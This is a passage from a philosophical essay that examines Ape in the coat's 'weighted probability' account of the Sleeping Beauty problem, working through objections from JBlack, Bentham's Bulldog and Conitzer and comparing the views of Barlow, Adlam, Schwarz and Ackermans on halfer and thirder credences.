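Whether two such pairs are equivalent depends on what credences are. Constructivists hold that preferences are fundamental and that probabilities only represent them, so they would treat two pairs as equivalent if both yield the same preferences. Realists hold that credences are real psychological states that help cause preferences, so two people could have the same preferences but different credences.

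Elliott is a realist who allows unfamiliar scales of measurement. Lengths can be measured on a scale where joining two rods multiplies their numbers instead of adding them, without changing how long the rods are. Credences can also be measured on an unfamiliar scale if the rule for combining them with utilities changes to match. Roughly, each new credence must depend only on the old credence, each new utility must depend only on the old utility, and the two must remain independent of each other. State-dependent utilities fail this condition because a prize with one old utility ends up with several new ones.

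Elliott does not discuss Sleeping Beauty, but P′ and U′ fail the condition too. Heads and tails have the same value of P but different values of P′. If Beauty makes one bet per experiment, winning 1 has a weighted utility of 3/2 when the coin lands heads and 3/4 when it lands tails. By Elliott's standard, the weighted pair is a different psychological theory from the unweighted pair, though both recommend the same bets.

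Ape in the coat could avoid this result by becoming a constructivist, but has ruled that out. *Beauty and the Bets* denies that probability theory reduces to decision theory. In a late reply below that post, Ape in the coat concedes that people can consistently split expected utility however they like, but adds that "this is not a way to carve reality by its joints". Someone who thinks that more than betting determines whether a probability is correct needs more than equal bets to show that two probability claims mean the same thing.

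### What the counting rule adds

The author also gives a fixed rule for getting from P to P′. Both camps know the schedule of awakenings, so anyone can recover P from P′ by dividing each weighted probability by the number of awakenings for that outcome and rescaling. The thirder's 1/3 and 2/3 for heads and tails become 1/3 and 1/3, which rescale to 1/2 and 1/2, so halfers and thirders agree about the coin.

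This conversion can also reveal a real disagreement. If someone reports a weighted probability of 1/4 for heads, dividing 1/4 by one awakening and 3/4 by two gives 1/4 and 3/8, which rescale to 2/5 and 3/5. That person thinks the coin is biased or has made a mistake. The person with the 9/10 coin can't use the rule to justify that number either, because a fair coin gives P′(heads) = 9/10 only if heads brings nine times as many awakenings as tails.

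Even so, saying that the two statements "mean exactly the same thing" is too strong, because they imply each other only under this schedule of awakenings. With three awakenings on tails, P = 1/2 would correspond to P′ = 1/4. Similarly, for someone driving at 50 kilometres an hour, "the town is 100 kilometres away" and "the town is two hours away" imply each other, but one is about distance and the other about time. The author only needs to show that the two statements can both be true, and the counting rule does show this.

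The rule also explains why the author considers Elga right and Lewis wrong about P′. Lewis's values of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 add up to 1 over the same three situations, so the author treats them as a rival attempt to define weighted probability. The author thinks the lack of new evidence on waking is a good reason for P to stay the same, but that P′ can change when the weight does.

The post explicitly complains that Lewis's numbers give wrong results when Beauty combines them with the same weighted utilities as Elga's. If she bets on heads at each waking, Lewis's numbers make even odds look fair (½ × 1 − ¼ − ¼ = 0), although she would win 1 on heads and lose 2 on tails. But a Lewisian could apply the author's formula too. It would double the loss at each tails awakening, since P is 1/2 there and Lewis's figure is 1/4. The break-even prize would then be 2, which is correct. If thirders may adjust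 their utilities for bets that pay once per experiment, it is hard to see why Lewisians may not adjust theirs for bets that pay at each waking.

The author has a better argument from the counting rule. Lewis's measure gives each run a total weight of one and divides it among the awakenings, whereas P′ gives every awakening full weight. If Lewis's 1/2 were a value of P′, undoing the count would give heads a probability of 2/3, and the coin would not be fair. Lewis could answer that he was stating Beauty's credence and was not counting awakenings.

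A thirder can give the same answer, and this is the main limit of the translation. The post says that weighted probabilities "do not represent the credence that a rational agent should have", and Elga had asked about that credence. A thirder might accept the definition of P′, the conversion rule and every number in the post, and still hold that a rational Beauty wakes up more confident of tails than of heads. The author denies this. Using separate terms, as Chalmers's test recommends, lets both sides state clearly that they disagree about whether Beauty's confidence should match P or P′.

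The author relies on the earlier posts for an answer, especially the argument that two awakenings in the same run are not mutually exclusive. For readers who accepted that argument, the May post explains what thirders had been calculating. It also gives those who rejected it a useful way to convert the numbers, but no new reason to think that Beauty's credence in Heads should be 1/2.

### JBlack's objection

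A commenter, JBlack, thought the new concept was unnecessary because the thirder's credence is already an ordinary probability. A probability space consists of a set of states, a family of subsets of it, and a measure that assigns numbers to those subsets, giving the whole set 1. Beauty is uncertain about both the coin and the day, so JBlack took the states to be pairs such as "tails, Tuesday". Whenever the researchers question her, exactly one pair is the actual one. "Heads, Tuesday" can get probability zero. JBlack complained that the author's sample space "smears whole timelines into one element" and so cannot represent what Beauty is unsure of.

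Another commenter, Duschkopf, defended the author, arguing that the indexical sample space captures the thirder's position because it yields exactly the thirder's numbers. Duschkopf thought that thirders have to rely on indexicals, and that their numbers follow once they assume that Monday and Tuesday exclude each other. "Math is not a judge of our assumptions here", Duschkopf wrote. The open question is whether those assumptions fit the real experiment. Thirders think they do and call the results probabilities, while halfers think they don't and call them weighted.

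The author gave the same reply as to Elga's model, that JBlack's pairs are a valid sample space, but for an experiment with only one awakening per run. In Beauty's experiment, "today is Monday" has no "stable truth value" over a tails run, so it cannot be an event. The author appealed to Andrey Kolmogorov, whose axioms are the standard foundation of probability theory. Kolmogorov defined an experiment as a set of repeatable conditions, where each repetition produces exactly one result.

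The author added that the problem could be avoided without the amnesia. One could then divide the run into two successive experiments, one on Monday, when the coin is still uncertain, and one on Tuesday, which happens only after tails. "Today" would have a fixed meaning in each. But a Beauty with amnesia doesn't know which experiment she is in. The author allowed that she may have a "vague feeling" about the day, and identified this feeling with the weighted probability of a Monday awakening.

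JBlack answered with a simpler case. Suppose there is no coin, and the researchers always wake Beauty twice, with amnesia in between. How confident should she be that it is Monday? A model whose outcomes are whole runs of the experiment cannot represent this question. The author accepted that in this experiment P(Monday) and P(Tuesday) are both 1, that Beauty has no coherent credence that this is her first awakening, and that the 1/2 people want to give is again a weighted probability. This is a considerable drawback, because the answer 1/2 depends only on her inability to tell two awakenings apart, and many halfers, including Lewis, would give it too.

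Barlow (2024), in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, works out the mathematics of JBlack's proposal. Barlow, a mathematician, distinguishes an observer outside the experiment, who sees only how the coin lands, from one who wakes inside it and is uncertain about both the coin and the day. The pairs of coin and day form a space that satisfies all of Kolmogorov's axioms, and "it is Monday" is an event in it. But the axioms don't say how likely each pair is. For that, Barlow considers four further principles, the first of which is a technical condition that excludes impossible cases. Applied to Beauty, the other three are:

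- Indifference: if Beauty knows which awakenings take place, she should think each of them equally likely to be the present one.
- Equivalent information: if she knows that it is Monday, she and an outsider who knows that she is awake on Monday have the same information, so they should give heads the same probability, 1/2. (Barlow imagines the outsider telephoning her cell.)
- The Principal Principle: her probability for the coin should equal the objective one, given that she wakes at all, which is again 1/2.

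No measure satisfies all of these when the number of awakenings depends on the coin. Indifference and equivalent information give each of the three pairs 1/3. Replacing equivalent information with the Principal Principle gives Lewis's 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. *Revisiting the Sleeping Beauty problem* likewise derives both 1/2 and 1/3 from a single mathematical method, depending on whether the day is a random variable alongside the coin.

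JBlack was therefore right that 1/3 needs no new kind of mathematical object. The values of P′ are the same as those of Barlow's thirder measure, which is an ordinary probability measure. The post defines P′ as a measure on a three-member set with a total of 1. The axioms place no restriction on whether several members can occur in one run of the experiment. But the author was right that satisfying the axioms doesn't make a measure the correct one for Beauty. JBlack's last comment claims only that Beauty's credences can satisfy the axioms, which the author could have accepted.

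They still disagreed about what a single trial is. The author counts a whole run of the experiment as one trial, because that is what the researchers would repeat, while JBlack counts each occasion on which they ask Beauty for her credence. Kolmogorov's account of repeatable experiments favours the author, since a Tuesday awakening is not a fresh repetition of anything. But people also have credences about things that can't be repeated, such as whether a particular old letter is a forgery, and in those cases the possibilities only have to be mutually exclusive answers to the question someone is asking. In Barlow's terms, the author gives Beauty the outside observer's probability space, where it makes no sense to ask what day it is now, and JBlack gives her one where she can ask that.

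## Later objections and the author's replies (2024 to 2026)

The exchange with JBlack left open whether Beauty can have a credence in "today is Monday", and most of the later objections return to that question. *No, You Don't Need Self-Locating Evidence* restates Ape in the coat's position in reply to another blogger, a thirder who thinks people should treat evidence about their place in the world like any other evidence. Ape in the coat holds that probability measures uncertainty between trials, never within one. Beauty can have a credence about the coin because she doesn't know whether she is in a heads trial or a tails trial. But after tails, both wakings belong to the same trial, so she can't have a credence about which one is happening now.

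The rule allows some beliefs about time. If the researchers wake you only on Monday after heads and only on Tuesday after tails, "today" means the day of the single waking in this trial, and "today is Monday" has probability 1/2. The author also accepts an example from the other blogger, in which you wake in a dark bunker, knowing that one copy of you is in California and another in Paris. The author gives each city probability 1/2 and thinks the other copy makes no difference.

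The bunkers are harder to reconcile with the rule than the author suggests. Every trial has someone in California and someone in Paris, so "I am in Paris" can be true in half of the trials only if there is a further fact about which of them I am. One reader, who mostly agreed with the essay, remarked that "all the work is being done by your theory of personal identity". The author's earlier verdict on the copies in Rooms 1 and 2 depended on that theory in the same way.

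### The die and the leap day

In *Debate With Ape In The Coat About Anthrpics*, the other blogger, Bentham's Bulldog, describes several cases meant to show that Ape in the coat's view is absurd. In one, you wake on 100 billion days, each time with no memory of the earlier ones, and roll a million-sided die. A fair coin was flipped beforehand. If it landed heads, every die always lands on 483,333, and if it landed tails, the dice are fair. You wake, roll, and get 483,333.

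If you have learned only that the number comes up at some point in the trial, heads and tails are still about equally likely. A tails trial has 100 billion fair rolls, which will produce the number about 100,000 times, so it is practically certain to come up. Heads seems almost certain because a fair die has only one chance in a million of giving that number on any one roll.

This case is harder for the author than the original problem, because you wake equally often whichever way the coin lands. Thirders and Lewisian halfers would both start at 1/2 and favour heads by about a million to one after the roll. The author can recommend the same bets. Someone who bets on heads after every roll of 483,333 wins 100 billion times if the coin landed heads and loses about 100,000 times if it landed tails, so odds of a million to one are fair. The author therefore has to say that you should bet at those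 odds while thinking heads no more likely than tails.

In another case, you wake every day for four years, one of which is a leap year, and again remember nothing of the previous days. You get a cake every day except the leap day, when someone stabs you in the eye. Bentham's Bulldog objects that, on the author's view, you can't even think "probably I won't be stabbed today", because the cakes and the stabbing both happen in every trial and so each have probability 1.

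The author can give sensible practical advice here too. If someone offers to sell you goggles each morning, you can weigh 1,461 payments against one injury, just as you would if the risk that morning were 1/1,461, which is also the weighted probability of the leap day. But someone who wakes up in this experiment would want to know how worried to be, and it seems reasonable to be fairly calm. The author has to explain that calm without appealing to a low credence in being stabbed today.

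Bentham's Bulldog wrote up these cases after debating Ape in the coat on video, and later added a note that Ape in the coat felt misrepresented on some points. But the verdicts on the die and the leap day follow from the author's published model, and the leap day verdict matches what the author had already conceded to JBlack.

### A bet on "today is Monday"

A reader of the Substack essay, who had once found the author's series convincing, raised a similar objection about betting. A bookmaker could offer Beauty a bet on "today is Monday" when she wakes, and at that moment the question has a definite answer. The reader thought the author's Beauty could either accept any bet that pays on Monday, because a Monday waking is certain to happen, or refuse to bet, because the question is ill-defined. The reader called both options "underwhelming".

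Ape in the coat had worked out a better option in the argument with JBlack. Suppose that at every waking Beauty can bet on Monday, winning w if she is right and losing l if it is Tuesday. With P(Monday) = 1 and P(Tuesday) = 1/2, her expected gain per trial is

P(Monday) × w − P(Tuesday) × l = w − l/2.

This is zero when w is half of l, so the fair odds are 1:2. A thirder arrives at the same odds, as with the ice-cream stands.

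The calculation assumes that the bookmaker comes at every waking. Suppose instead that the bookmaker comes once per trial, and after tails picks one of the two days at random. The visit then falls on a Monday in 3/4 of trials. "The bookmaker comes on a Monday" is an ordinary event, so the author can give it a probability of 3/4. A thirder who meets the bookmaker also gets 3/4, because a visit was certain at the heads waking but had an even chance at each tails waking.

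So the author's Beauty can deal with the bookmaker. But calling the thirder's 2/3 a weighted probability doesn't show that Beauty can't have a degree of confidence about a question that has an answer when she asks it. To show that, the author needs the rule about trials, which the reader and JBlack reject.

### Two coins

Ape in the coat does let Beauty's credence change in a case from Conitzer's *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (2015). The researchers toss two fair coins on Sunday. They wake Beauty on both days, with amnesia in between, and show her the first coin on Monday and the second on Tuesday. She can't tell the coins apart. When she sees one of them, how confident should she be that the two coins match?

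| | HH | HT | TH | TT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability on Sunday | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Monday's coin | heads | heads | tails | tails |
| Tuesday's coin | heads | tails | heads | tails |

On Sunday her credence in a match is 1/2. If she later sees heads, she can rule out TT. Three possibilities remain, and if they are still equally likely, her credence in a match is 1/3, because only HH is a match. If she sees tails, she rules out HH instead and again gets 1/3. Meacham's rule for double halfers gives this result, and so does the author's method, which treats Beauty as observing the event that heads (or tails) turns up at some waking in the trial.

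Conitzer thinks nobody could reasonably hold these credences. Beauty knows on Sunday that she will drop to 1/3 whatever she sees. If the researchers then tell her what day it is, she returns to 1/2, which she could also have predicted, since either day has the same effect. The second shift is especially strange because she neither sleeps nor forgets anything in between. A thirder stays at 1/2 throughout, because two of the four wakings at which Beauty sees heads are in HH.

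Ape in the coat replies that Conitzer has rediscovered the boy-or-girl puzzle. In a family with two children, the probability that both are boys is 1/3 if at least one is a boy, and 1/2 if the first is a boy. On the author's account, Beauty first learns that at least one coin landed heads, and then that the first coin did, so both of her shifts are ordinary responses to new information. The author adds that thirders are in no position to object, since they change their credence in response to a waking that they knew would happen and that, unlike seeing a coin, rules out no trials.

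The comparison leaves out the other answers a family could give. Suppose someone asks the parents whether they have at least one boy. They say yes with probability 3/4, and the chance that the children are the same sex is then 1/3. They say no with probability 1/4, and then both children are certainly girls. The average is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2, the same as before the question. If the parents say yes and then say whether the first child is a boy, the chance of a match rises to 1/2 or falls to 0, and the average is again the previous value, 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3.

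Beauty's shifts in credence don't average out in this way, because either face moves her to 1/3 and either day moves her back to 1/2. The author is right that she rules out trials in this case and not when she merely wakes. But the author had used conservation of expected evidence to distinguish real probabilities from weighted ones, and that principle also applies when someone learns something. If a change that Beauty can predict with certainty counts against the thirder's 1/3, it should count against this 1/3 too.

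The author also defends the number 1/3 with a short computer program. In each simulated trial, Beauty can bet once, after seeing heads, that the other coin is heads too. She wins 2 in HH and loses 1 in HT or TH, so she breaks even on average, as she should if the probability is 1/3. But the program has her make no bet in TT. If she instead bets on a match whichever face she sees, still once per trial, she also wins 2 in TT, and her average gain is (2 − 1 − 1 + 2)/4 = 1/2. The fair odds for this plan are even, which corresponds to a probability of 1/2.

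The program therefore fits a Beauty who has decided in advance to look for heads. The author also required an advance choice in the Technicolor case, and in Conitzer's example when a commenter raised it under an earlier post. A Beauty who has chosen tails and sees tails updates to 1/3, but if she has chosen nothing, or sees the other face, she has observed only "heads or tails" and stays at 1/2. In the later essay, the author drops this condition and lets her update on either face.

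Restoring the condition would help only a little. If Beauty has chosen heads, her credence on Monday is equally likely to be 1/3 or 1/2. It averages 5/12 and never exceeds 1/2, so she still expects it to fall, though she can't be certain that it will. When she sees tails, she also has to act as though she didn't know which face she was looking at. The author can avoid the predictable drop or let Beauty use everything she sees, but has not found a way to do both.

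Conitzer considers another way out for halfers. Beauty could treat her present waking as a random pick from all the wakings in the trial. She would then be certain to see heads in HH but would have only an even chance of it in HT or TH, so

P(HH | heads) = (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8) = 1/2.

If the researchers instead let Beauty sleep through any day whose coin landed tails, she would see heads at every waking, and the same method would give 1/3. A halfer who accepts this must also accept that Beauty's credence on seeing heads depends on what the researchers would have done if the coin had landed tails. Ape in the coat has argued from the start that nothing in the experiment picks a waking at random, and so can't use the method.

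### Other accounts of the disagreement

Some philosophers who don't discuss Ape in the coat's post have also tried to say what the two camps disagree about. In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) argues that reason never requires any particular "pure" self-locating credence, meaning a credence about which of several places in a single possible world is yours. Uncertainty about when you woke up this morning is usually not pure, because you woke at only one time and the different answers describe different possible worlds.

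In one of Adlam's examples, a machine makes five copies of someone and randomly assigns them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10. It then keeps them in a coma for a year and feeds each in proportion to its number. When they wake, each copy bets on its own number. If they want as many copies as possible to win, they should all bet on 1. If they care about each copy in proportion to its mass, they should all bet on 10, because that copy has 10/18 of the total. Once they have chosen a goal, there is nothing left to investigate, and their "credences" just express that goal. Someone betting on an ordinary coin, however, still has to find out whether the coin is fair after choosing a goal.

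Adlam mentions Sleeping Beauty only in passing, but thinks the argument supports double halfers. Rationality may determine how Beauty divides her credence between a heads world and a tails world, but she can divide the tails share between Monday and Tuesday as she likes. Elga's argument requires the two days to be equally likely given tails. Without that step, his other equation, P(H1) = P(T1), allows any credence in heads up to 1/2, depending on how much credence Beauty gives to T2.

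Adlam and Ape in the coat thus agree about the coin, but Adlam lets Beauty have any consistent credence that it is Monday, while Ape in the coat lets her have none. Adlam's view gives little support to the claim that the dispute is purely verbal. Halfers and thirders would still disagree about heads, and two people who gave Monday different credences might care about different things while using words in the same way.

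Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, doubts that either camp has simply miscalculated, and traces the dispute to a deeper one about rationality. Schwarz separates what Beauty's evidence supports when she wakes from how she should revise her Sunday beliefs. The evidence supports 1/3, by the same calculation as for the observer who finds her awake on a random day, but the best revision of her Sunday beliefs gives 1/2.

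Schwarz looks for the best revision by asking which credences Beauty should expect, on Sunday, to be most accurate when she wakes. If only Monday counts, she should give heads 1/2 and be certain that it is Monday. But after tails she will have the same credences on Tuesday, when that certainty would be badly mistaken, so Schwarz counts both days. If Beauty averages her accuracy over the wakings in a trial, the heads waking has a weight of 1/2 and each tails waking 1/4, which leads to Lewis's credences. If she adds up her accuracy instead, each waking has a weight of 1/2, and rescaling the weights so that they sum to 1 gives each waking 1/3. Ape in the coat rescales the same three weights to get weighted probability.

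Schwarz prefers averaging because of cases like Fred's. A teleporter will recreate Fred on one moon if a coin lands heads and on two moons if it lands tails. If Fred adds up accuracy instead of averaging it, he should wake with a credence of 2/3 in tails. By the same reasoning, anyone who wonders whether people constantly split into copies should grow ever more confident that they do, without any unexpected evidence.

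This gives the verbal reading some support, because "the evidence supports 1/3" and "the best revision gives 1/2" can both be true, and halfers and thirders might each have had one of these statements in mind. But they would still have to settle how confident Beauty should be in heads. Schwarz holds that this depends on her earlier beliefs as well as her present evidence, while many arguments for 1/3 assume that only her present evidence matters. People could state that disagreement without using the word "credence". Schwarz's own answer is Lewisian, so Beauty's credence in heads rises to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday, a result Ape in the coat rejects.

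Ackermans objects that averaging gives different answers to versions of the problem that everyone had treated as the same. In Schwarz's version, the researchers erase Beauty's memory of Monday only after tails. In Lewis's version they erase it either way, so after heads she also wakes on Wednesday with only her Sunday beliefs to go on. Averaging then divides the weight of heads between Monday and Wednesday. Each of the three wakings in the experiment has a weight of 1/4, so her credence in heads becomes 1/3. In Elga's version the drug also erases her memory of Tuesday, and the answer is 3/7. It is hard to see why Beauty's credence on Monday should depend on what she will remember on Wednesday.

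Ackermans repairs the method by averaging only over wakings that Beauty can't tell apart, which restores 1/2 in all three versions. But if she also cares about how accurate she will be after learning that it is Monday, the best credence in heads drops to about 0.42 on a common measure of accuracy. Ackermans concludes that even this improved defence probably doesn't support Lewis's position.

The argument from lucid dreams, described earlier, bears more directly on the verbal reading. Ackermans uses only rules that Lewisian halfers already apply to their own credences, so they can't answer the argument by saying that thirders mean something else by "credence". Ape in the coat doesn't accept those rules for statements about today. In the author's model, waking from a dream still doesn't rule out any trial, and the probability of heads stays at 1/2. Ackermans grants that the dream argument doesn't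 refute double halfers, but says they have problems of their own, and cites Conitzer's example as one.
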